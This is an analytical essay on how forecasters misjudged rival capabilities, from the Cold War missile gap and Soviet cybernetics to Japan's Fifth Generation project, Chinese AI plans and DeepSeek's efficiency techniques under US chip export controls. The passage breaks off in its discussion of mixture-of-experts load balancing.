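But budgets can't explain most of the error. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet it forecast about 150 launchers for mid-1961. The State Department had none to buy either, and its June 1961 estimate of 75 to 125 was higher than the CIA's at the time. In February 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force's figure of 185 was within the range the other agencies accepted. The services' forecasts differed by a few dozen launchers, but all were too high by well over a hundred.

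The Air Force also defended its higher figures by arguing that the Soviet missile was better than the other agencies believed, and that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", not only a strong deterrent. If both had been true, a larger force would have made sense. But an organisation's interests can influence which assumptions seem reasonable to it. Thielmann thinks it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives, but he notes that it benefited from high estimates.

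The Army and Navy came closest on ICBMs, but that doesn't show that they read the evidence better, because anyone who usually estimates low will do well when the true number is low. In June 1961 most of the agencies expected the Soviets to have 250 to 300 medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe, ready to launch very soon, but the Army doubted it. By September the agencies had photographs of about 200 launch pads for these missiles in the western Soviet Union and estimated that 250 to 300 launchers were already operational. Kaplan adds that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

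### How "could have" became "will have"

Stoertz pointed out that the agencies neither published the estimates nor compared Soviet forces with American ones. But politicians used the estimates' general message, and sometimes their specific conclusions, to attack or defend President Eisenhower's administration.

The usual comparison set the most missiles that the Soviets might be able to build against the number that the United States planned to build. According to Kaplan, the United States was due to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961, which looked alarmingly few next to 500 Soviet missiles. A fair comparison would have used the maximum for both countries or the plan for both.

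In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. By October 1960 Senator John F. Kennedy, then running for president, was saying on television that in missiles the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us". Most of his listeners could not have known that this claim began as a statement about what the Soviets could build.

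The administration tried to explain the difference in January 1960. Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones showed what the Soviets would probably do. Many senators distrusted the change. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing a week later, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that the agencies had also gathered more evidence. The new figures were better, but they were hard to defend because they were lower, used a new method and came out in an election year. Eisenhower also knew of secret evidence that he would not reveal.

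Specialists could be misled too. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles as well as 500. They thought the lower figures were generous to the optimists. Kaplan explains that they had seen mainly Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies predicted only 50.

### How satellites corrected the count

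In August 1960 Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, returned usable film. Bird and Bird report that this one mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more for this problem, because showing that there are few launch sites means looking almost everywhere they could be.

Analysts needed more satellite pictures, and had to know what an operational site looked like, before they could settle the question. By comparing photographs with the launch pads at the test range, they identified two ICBM complexes in June and July 1961 and found that many other suspected locations had none. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had reported that spring that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. His report alone would not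 have been enough, but it agreed with the photographs.

CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September, cut the agencies' estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported that officials had reduced their maximum from about 200 missiles to under 50.

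Knowing roughly how many launchers the Soviets already had also improved the forecasts. In June 1961 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 150 to 300 launchers in mid-1963. In September they lowered the forecast to 75 to 125, while the Air Force predicted about 250. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

### Whether overestimating was the cheaper mistake

Some people would still defend the high estimates, even though the true number is now known. If the United States had prepared for 200 Soviet missiles and found four, it would have wasted money, but if it had prepared for four and faced 200, a surprise attack might have destroyed most of its bombers on the ground. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* opens with Kennedy making this argument. Since nobody could be certain, he said, "I want us to err on the side of security."

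This is a good argument for preparing for more missiles than one expects, but overestimating does harm beyond the expense. At the same event, the historian Timothy Naftali said Soviet records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. An American build-up against missiles that did not exist could make that fear worse. High estimates also helped Khrushchev, who wanted Americans to believe in his missiles while he put pressure on them over Berlin. Even now, it is hard to say whether this harm was smaller than the risk of being caught unprepared.

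If underestimating does more harm than overestimating, that is a reason to plan for a higher number, but not to raise the estimate itself. Suppose that preparing for one missile too few does nine times as much harm as preparing for one too many. Planners then minimize expected harm by preparing for the number that has a 90% chance of being high enough. In general, if each missile of shortfall does harm U and each missile of excess does harm O, they should choose the number that has a probability of U / (U + O) of being high enough, which here is 9 / (9 + 1).

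Suppose an analyst thinks that the rival most likely has around 40 missiles, with a 10% chance of more than 150. A planner who fears a shortfall should prepare for 150. But if the analyst reports 150 as a best guess, readers will think there is roughly a 50% chance that the true number is higher. Over many such reports, the true number would exceed the reported one about one time in ten, when readers expected it about half the time. The reports would be miscalibrated, even though the analyst chose the higher number on purpose and for a sensible reason.

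It would also worsen the analyst's expected Brier score, which is best when analysts report the probability they believe. The planner may also add a safety margin without knowing that the analyst has already added one.

The 1957 and 1958 figures are easier to defend on these grounds than the February 1960 figure, because the agencies labelled the earlier figures as capabilities. In 1960 they presented 140 to 200 launchers as what the Soviet programme would provide. Readers had no reason to think the agencies had raised this figure for safety, and it is not clear that the agencies had.

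A simple remedy is to give both the possible and the probable number, and label them. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, objected that the agencies had left out the largest force the Soviets could have. He put that force at as many as 200 launchers and the probable number at 75 to 125. Both figures were far too high, but a reader could tell which was which. But labels help only if readers notice them. Thielmann describes a 1999 estimate of foreign missile threats in which the agencies gave both "could" and "most likely" judgments, but put the worst cases first.

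## Taking plans and publications for capability: from Soviet cybernetics to China's 2017 AI plan

In October 1962, about a year after satellites had disproved the missile gap, Kennedy administration officials began to worry about a Soviet lead in computing. Their evidence came mostly from the Communist Party's programme, Soviet books and journals, and claims by Soviet scientists who wanted to run the economy by computer. Some American computer scientists drew similar conclusions from a Japanese research plan in the 1980s, as did many observers from a Chinese plan after 2017.

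Plans and publications are attractive evidence because outsiders can easily get and count them. They show what a country's leaders want and what its researchers are working on. But several other things have to go right before a country has a working technology, and in all three cases the people who raised the alarm overlooked at least one of them.

| Case | Indicator | Inferred capability | Outcome | Missing link |
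|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet cybernetics, 1961–1966 | Party programme, institutes, journals, computer centres | An economy run by computers from about 1970 | No national network | Ministries willing to share control, and enough computers |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | A ten-year national plan | A Japanese lead in computing | Working parallel machines, but little of the promised intelligence | Scientific discoveries, and a use for special hardware |
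| Chinese AI, 2017–2021 | A national plan, papers, patents, parameter counts | A Chinese lead in AI by 2025 or 2030 | Behind in early 2023, but much closer by 2026 | Training that makes a large model useful |

### Soviet cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in 1948. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) how the Soviet press attacked it as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, and how Soviet scientists took it up eagerly after Stalin's death. Economists began to describe the whole Soviet economy as a system of feedback loops, and proposed a nationwide network of regional computer centres to collect and process economic data. In October 1961 the Party adopted a programme that promised wide use of computers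 in industry, planning and management.

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. John J. Ford, who led the work, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, President Kennedy's special assistant. Ford wrote that the Communist countries had a joint programme to win the East-West conflict through cybernetics, while the United States had none. He was writing as a private citizen, because the CIA had taken no official position.

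On 20 October, in the middle of the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning on to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that the Soviets' full commitment to cybernetics would give them "a tremendous advantage", and that by 1970 they might have whole groups of factories controlled by computers that taught themselves. If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". He wrote only that the Soviets "may" have this technology, but his conclusion depended entirely on what Americans did, as if Soviet success were already certain.

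To run their industry through a computer network by 1970, Soviet leaders had to pay for the network, factories had to make enough computers, engineers had to link them, and ministries had to hand over honest data and act on the results. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan had about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). An observer who looked only at the leaders' commitment would give a much higher figure.

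CIA analysts tried to measure the programme by counting its parts, and reported in *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) that the number of Soviet cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in a year. But by their own account, the new institutes at Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres. Cybernetics was also a broad label. A Soviet index of the subject had more than 80 main headings, including game theory, queueing theory and mathematical genetics. Gerovitch explains that researchers in fields that had suffered under Stalin gave them cybernetic names for protection, so that genetics, for example, became "biological cybernetics". Part of the growth the analysts reported was therefore existing work that had been renamed.

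The count of computer centres had a different fault. The analysts knew of 240 centres in December 1964 and 350 a year later, and they thought these might become nodes in a national network. In a footnote they described the extra 110 as "built or identified" in 1965, so nobody could tell how much of the increase came from Soviet construction and how much from American searching. The count also showed little about computing power. According to Gerovitch, a Soviet computer centre rarely had more than one machine, and no network linked the centres.

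The same analysts were sometimes more careful than the scare suggests. In 1966 they wrote that the network was still at an early stage. They also blamed Soviet weakness in computing on poor production technology rather than a lack of scientific knowledge, which was a good diagnosis. Two years earlier, however, the CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) had judged Soviet AI research "about as advanced" as American work and expected it to progress at least as quickly. The report relied chiefly on Soviet publications. It added that once the theories became designs, Soviet engineers would probably be able to produce the equipment, which assumed away the production problem that the agency later identified.

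The publications were quite good evidence about Soviet research. In 1966 CIA analysts singled out a mathematical method for pattern recognition developed by M. A. Ayzerman and his colleagues, and Western researchers later built on it in machine learning. The mistake was to treat good theory as a sign that the Soviets would soon have many machines and an economy organised around them.

In 1963 the Soviets founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow to develop the computerised planning system. A CIA memorandum of February 1964 reported that they had chosen a site for the system's Moscow centre and that architects and engineers were working on the plans. But Gerovitch found that the institute had a few crowded rooms and no computer. Its first machine, which was slow and unreliable, arrived in 1967, and the staff put it in a local high school. The institute did not get its own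 building until the mid-1970s. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968.

*The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes the most ambitious plan for the network, by the Kiev computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. He wanted to link some 20,000 computers at factories and other sites to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. The project would have taken 30 years, 20 billion roubles and 300,000 operators. If the 350 centres that the CIA had counted had one computer each, they would have had less than 2% of the computers he needed.

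Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, in 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, persuaded it to allow computers at important production sites but not a network connecting them. Officials who ran the existing planning system had opposed the network for years because it threatened their jobs and power.

Historians differ on how much the Soviet leaders ever supported the plan. Reynolds thinks they shared Glushkov's ambition at first, while Gerovitch writes that government officials were sceptical of radical reform. If Reynolds is right, the CIA's analysts understood what the leaders wanted and missed only that the ministries could stop it. Outsiders can easily overlook this kind of obstacle, especially in a dictatorship, where they tend to assume that officials carry out what the leaders announce.

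Some Americans doubted the threat from the start. In a letter of 1 November 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow compared Soviet mathematical planning to the planning that American companies already did for their own operations. He accepted that the Soviets were collecting a lot of economic data, but pointed out that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Arrow then joined a panel that Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, set up to study the question. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

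Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who worked with the panel, later recalled that its members had dismissed a CIA report as "a fairy story". He joked that they had been too honest, because a frightening verdict would have brought their own field all the money it could use. Simon may not be a reliable judge of his own colleagues' honesty, and the Pentagon began funding AI generously in 1963 anyway. But the panel stood to gain from exaggerating the threat, so its scepticism deserved extra weight.

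### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had reported on the project ten years earlier, recalled that its ultimate goal was complete hardware and software systems for "knowledge information processing". The Japanese also hoped to answer the charge that they only exploited other countries' ideas.

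The project's engineers chose *logic programming*, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given each family member's parents and a rule that defines a grandparent, it can list all the grandparents. Many processors would search for such conclusions at once.

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck raised the alarm in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum had pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in fields such as medicine. According to McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), their two main claims were that this kind of work, which they called knowledge engineering, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organised an effort to compete.

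Americans did organise a response. Companies set up a joint research corporation, MCC, in Austin, Texas. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme in AI and parallel computing that it expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. The Japanese project was smaller. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. A small project can still lead to a large advance, but the alarm about a national challenge was well out of proportion to the project's resources.

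Japan's record gave people some reason to take the Fifth Generation plan seriously. Its companies had overtaken American ones in cars and had done very well in semiconductors. But in those industries they had improved products that others had shown to be possible, while the plan depended partly on discoveries that nobody had made.

John McCarthy, the American who coined the term "artificial intelligence", noticed this difference when he reviewed the book. He visited ICOT, the institute that ran the project, where about 40 researchers were then on three-year loans from computer companies. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed, but that some of the other goals, such as giving computers common sense, needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. When he asked, he was told that no one at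 the institute was working on common sense.

His forecast was accurate. At the end of the project, Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the engineers for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for their enormous gains from parallel processing. But they had concentrated on the machines and done little direct work on intelligence. They had also passed over neural networks and probabilistic methods, which proved more important to AI. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers needed a special machine for logic, and knowledge engineering never came to dominate computing.

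Japan's Fifth Generation project had benefits beyond finished products. Executives told The New York Times that such projects could be worthwhile even without useful products, and the newspaper reported that this one had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science (*'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, 1992). Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought that making the plan was the most valuable part, because it brought Japan's leading experts together and spread what they had learned to industry. If he is right, the plan had some value of its own, though not the kind that had alarmed the Americans.

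Feigenbaum was also right about one part of the Japanese challenge. For *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (1994), Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues visited 19 sites in March 1992 to study how the Japanese were using expert systems. According to Stanford University News Service, Feigenbaum concluded that Japanese companies had mastered the technology and made it part of their normal operations. One of them, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Anyone who looked only at sales of the Fifth Generation machines would have missed this. But skill with expert systems did not give Japan the general lead in computing that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned of.

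### Chinese AI from 2017 to 2023

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. It set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025, and dominate the AI industry by 2030.

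Schmidt's three dates matched the Chinese government's. A government usually sets targets to spur people on, so it will often miss them. A forecaster who adopts the targets unchanged assumes that everything will go to plan.

Counts of patents and papers seemed to support such forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, an opinion essay from June 2025, reports that by 2022 China was filing four times as many AI patents as the United States. But a filing shows only that somebody has claimed an invention. An examiner may reject the claim, and even a good patent may never lead to a product. Filings can also increase when invention does not, for example if officials reward companies for each one.

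Papers are better evidence of capability than plans, because other researchers can read and test them, but the conclusion can depend on how an analyst counts them. According to the World Economic Forum essay, China was closing the gap with the United States in the amount of leading research. To measure how widely AI skills had spread, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead counted the institutions in each country that had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. He concluded that China was comparatively weak. The essay calls this measure too narrow and cites China's rapid adoption of mobile payments and high-speed rail. The objection is reasonable, but adopting those technologies quickly is weak evidence of how well Chinese companies could build language models.

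In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. This was ten times as many as GPT-3, the best-known American model at the time, and many people took it as a sign that China had moved ahead.

Comparing GPT-3 and Wu Dao 2.0 by parameter count was misleading, partly because the two models used their parameters differently. GPT-3 used all its parameters for every word. Wu Dao 2.0 was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each word through only a few of its parts. Suppose one model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for each word, while another has 1 trillion but uses only 50 billion. The second model has ten times as many parameters but does about half as much calculation per word.

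Even between models of the same design, the number of parameters doesn't measure skill. A model also needs enough good text to learn from and further training to make it follow instructions. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of its own GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The company had trained the smaller model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output.

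OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. No Chinese company had a comparable product ready, and several hurried to announce one. In March 2023 Wang Zhigang, China's science minister, said that everyone can dribble and shoot a football, but that doing so as well as Lionel Messi is hard.

Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. The company showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and its shares fell by as much as 10% during the event. They recovered the next day, after early users found the chatbot better than the presentation had suggested. The awkward launch was therefore no better a guide to Chinese ability than Wu Dao's parameter count had been. But Baidu had been investing heavily in AI for about a decade and, judging by Ernie Bot, was still behind more than two years after Schmidt had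 predicted that China would catch up.

### Whether the forecasts were wrong in direction or only in date

After ChatGPT's release, many observers swung from overestimating China to underestimating it. Chinese models then improved quickly. According to the World Economic Forum essay, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was beating well-known models from Meta and Anthropic on common benchmarks by the end of 2024. By April 2026, CAISI estimated the American lead at about eight months.

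The essay's writer, who worked at Baidu from about 2013 to 2016, argues that this should have surprised nobody, because China's progress followed from its technical education, its spending on computing, and the close cooperation between its government, universities and companies. His argument about education is strong, since leading Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu and Baichuan grew out of university laboratories, and a country cannot train so many researchers in a year or two. It was too early to conclude from Ernie Bot that the investment had failed.

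But he was writing after the event, when it is easy to pick out causes that fit. The Soviet Union of the 1960s also had a national programme, excellent mathematicians and growing numbers of institutes, but it didn't get its network. An indicator that is present in both successes and failures is of little use in telling them apart. Suppose 90% of successful national technology efforts begin with a published plan, but so do 60% of those that fail. Someone who gave a country a 20% chance of success should raise it to only about 27% on seeing a plan. If 90% of successful efforts pass an early outside test of a working system, and only 10% of failed ones do, a pass should raise the chance from 20% to about 69%.

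Other differences between China and the Soviet Union would have been more useful to a forecaster in 2017. Chinese companies could buy large numbers of modern computers, whereas Soviet institutes waited years for one. Chinese companies also had a reason to adopt whatever worked because they were competing for hundreds of millions of users, while a Soviet ministry had good reason to resist a network that would expose its waste. An analyst could have checked these things at the time.

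The forecast that China would catch up by 2020 was wrong, and so was the forecast that it would be ahead by 2025, at least by CAISI's measure. The forecast for 2030 is still open. The broader claim that China would become a much stronger competitor was right but fairly safe, since a large country that spends heavily on a technology will usually get better at it. The riskier claim that China would gain on the United States also looks correct from 2023 onwards. It is harder to say how far China has come since 2017, because nobody then had a common test for measuring the gap in months.

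The Soviet forecast was wrong about direction as well as timing. Schlesinger had feared that self-teaching computers might be running Soviet industry by 1970, but by then the Politburo was refusing to connect the computers it had. More time would not have helped unless the ministries had changed their minds. In 2021 China mainly lacked better models and the skill to train them, and companies with money, computers and able researchers could work on both. An observer can therefore sometimes tell a late success from a failure by asking what is missing and whether anyone has the means and motive to supply it.

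A forecaster in 2017 could also have given each date its own probability. Suppose one had put the chance of a Chinese lead at 5% for 2020, 20% for 2025 and 40% for 2030. On the two dates that have passed, the average squared error would be about 0.02. Someone 90% sure of a Chinese lead at both dates would have an error of 0.81. The first forecaster would also have had no reason to dismiss China's chances after Ernie Bot, having already allowed for a slow start.

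## Taking chip limits for capability limits: the signals missed before DeepSeek R1

In 2017 Eric Schmidt predicted that China would be ahead of the United States in AI by 2025. In May 2024 he said that China was two or three years behind, and other American experts gave similar estimates in 2023 and 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, which did about as well on maths and programming tests as OpenAI's o1. Both are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first preview of o1 only four months earlier.

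Experts expected Chinese companies to lag mainly because China could not get enough advanced chips. They were right about the shortage, but they overestimated how far it would hold back the best Chinese companies. American analysts in the 1940s had made much the same mistake about Soviet uranium.

### The expert view in 2023 and 2024

The most careful statement of this view was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote it to show that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. They wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

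Skeptics of Chinese AI had good evidence. Wu Dao 2.0 and Ernie Bot had both disappointed, and Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. Censorship made chatbots harder to build. One Chinese chief executive joked that his country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Chips were another weakness, since 17 of the Chinese models the skeptics had studied used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones.

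Toner, Xiao and Ding also recalled the bomber gap and the missile gap, and warned that Americans tend to overestimate their competitors. But the atomic bombs were an equally good precedent for underestimating them, so the history was no reason to raise or lower an estimate.

Schmidt based his estimates more heavily on chips. In October 2023 he said at Harvard that China was "a couple years behind" and was having trouble keeping up without the best chips, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), though he also predicted that China would eventually win. On 7 May 2024 he told Bloomberg TV that the United States was probably two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity". *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024) also reports that he blamed China's difficulties on a shortage of semiconductors.

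He didn't specify what he meant by two or three years. He may have meant a *backward-looking lag*, which is how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level. If so, his estimate implied that the best Chinese models of May 2024 were no better than American models from mid-2021 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT. But in February 2024 DeepSeek had already published a small maths model that approached the scores of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Maths was a narrow test, but the result was hard to reconcile with a general lag of two or three years.

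He may instead have meant a *forward-looking lag*, which is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. On that reading, Chinese companies would have needed until 2026 or 2027 to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a week after he spoke. By DeepSeek's own tests, its V3 model roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024. His estimate was much too long on either reading. The Foreign Affairs estimate was closer because it was made a year earlier, when the frontier model was GPT-4.

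Schmidt changed his mind before R1 appeared. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he told another Harvard audience on 18 November 2024 that the United States was now behind China. In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, he said "I'm now wrong" and pointed to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba (transcribed in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). In December he gave an interview to ABC News (*Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed*, 2024). According to Quartz, he said China had caught up in the last six months.

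If his estimates from May and December were both right, Chinese companies had covered two and a half to three and a half years of American progress in about half a year. Followers can move faster than leaders, but he more likely overestimated the gap in May and then overcorrected. In April 2026, CAISI still found the United States ahead.

### From scarce chips to a lasting gap

In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy came to treat chips as a "chokepoint". The best models need an enormous amount of computation, so if China could neither make nor buy the chips for it, its models were expected to fall behind and stay there. Schmidt told his Harvard audience that he and others had known they could not contain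 software, because "it leaks", but had thought they could contain hardware.

But a shortage of chips doesn't translate directly into a number of years. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as its rival, and the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of G each year. "Effective" means that the figure counts better methods as well as more chips. If the rival knows the same methods, its backward-looking lag in years is:

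Lag = log R / log G

Suppose that each year leading companies use four times as much computing power and better methods make each calculation four times as useful. G is then 16, and a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power is only half a year behind. A rival that was two and a half years behind through lack of chips alone would have about a thousandth of the leader's computing power (16^2.5 = 1,024). If G were only 4, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be one year behind, and a rival with about a thirty-second would be two and a half years behind.

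These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a moderate shortage of chips could not by itself explain a gap of two or three years. DeepSeek acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. For the lag to be much longer than the chip shortage implied, Chinese engineers also had to be well behind in skill, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had argued they were. By 2024, anyone could check this for DeepSeek by reading its papers.

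### How DeepSeek got enough computing power

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was buying thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, before the export controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. Its builders chose a cheaper version of the chip and a simpler network, then wrote their own software to make up for slower connections. Each chip ran at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's standard system, but the cluster cost about half as much.

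Export controls stop new purchases but don't affect chips already in the country, and DeepSeek had a large amount of computing power before the controls began. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion operations per second on each chip in DeepSeek's cluster. Even at a fifth of that speed, the cluster could do as many calculations in three months as DeepSeek later needed to train V3. In practice, V3 would have been hard to train on it because the older chips had less memory and slower connections.

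Chinese companies could also buy more chips legally. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules. It kept most of the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government banned its sale to China in 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many. They could also rent advanced chips from American cloud providers, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had noted.

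Smuggling also made it impossible to be confident about how much computing power China had. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of reactions from the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi judged that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in enforcement.

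DeepSeek also got more out of each chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saved memory and sped up calculation. The chips also exchanged data while calculating, which made the H800's slow connections much less of a handicap. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the main stage took less than two months.

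China could therefore be short of chips overall while one company had enough to train a very good model. Experts who reasoned from the national shortage were estimating what the average Chinese laboratory could do, but the size of the gap depends on what the best one can do.

### Huawei's phone chip as an earlier warning

In late August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a 7-nanometre process. The number is a label for a generation of chipmaking, and lower numbers are more advanced. The American controls of October 2022 had aimed to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than about 14 nanometres.

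SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it used older ones and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Experts who had treated the newer machines as essential had overlooked this method, just as American analysts had overlooked another way for China to get enriched uranium in 1964. An earlier sign came in 2022, when TechInsights found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

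Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". The distinction was sensible, because a country that can make some chips may be unable to make enough. The phone was also weak evidence about language models, and DeepSeek went on to train V3 and R1 on Nvidia's chips. But it showed that a Chinese company could get past a technical limit within a year of the controls, at a cost. Anyone very confident that the same controls would keep Chinese AI years behind had reason to become less confident.

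In November 2024, Schmidt overcorrected, saying that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own. For DeepSeek, at least, that explanation was wrong. He had changed his estimate of Chinese AI but still assumed that its capability depended on chips.

### What DeepSeek had made public

| Date | What was public | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 onwards | High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100 chips | Enough computing power for large models |
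| February 2024 | A paper on a maths model, with a new reinforcement-learning method | A cheap way to improve reasoning |
| May 2024 | The V2 model, at very low prices | A model that was cheap to run |
| July 2024 | A long interview with Liang, in Chinese | An aim to invent new methods and build human-level AI |
| August 2024 | A paper on the design of the cluster | Skill in getting more from limited hardware |
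| 20 November 2024 | A preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite | Maths scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview |
| December 2024 | The V3 model and a detailed report | Rough parity with GPT-4o, and a mention of R1 |

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that V3's reasoning was improved by training it on output from the DeepSeek R1 series of models. Anyone who read the report in December could tell that R1 existed and what it was for.

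### What each technique saved or added

V2's *attention compression* reduced the memory needed to run the model. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation these lists take up a lot of memory, which limits how many users one chip can serve.

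DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one much shorter list from which the model can reconstruct both. V3 also uses this method and stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, less than 2% of the 32,768 it would store with ordinary attention. DeepSeek reported that V2 stored 93% less than its previous large model, which already stored less than ordinary attention would require. These savings are one reason DeepSeek could charge so little.

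The mixture-of-experts design, which Wu Dao 2.0 had also used, saved calculation in training as well as in use. For each token, V3 chooses 8 of 256 specialised parts, or experts, and adds a shared one, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about one eighteenth, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

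6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Here 14.8 × 10¹² is the number of tokens in V3's main training. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The real saving is less than eighteenfold, because a model that used all its parameters would probably have performed better. Even so, V3 needed only about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations above which the 2023 US executive order required companies to report a training run, so an observer who watched only for runs of that size would have missed it.

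This design wastes computing capacity if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit mostly idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert a score, which they lowered slightly when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused.

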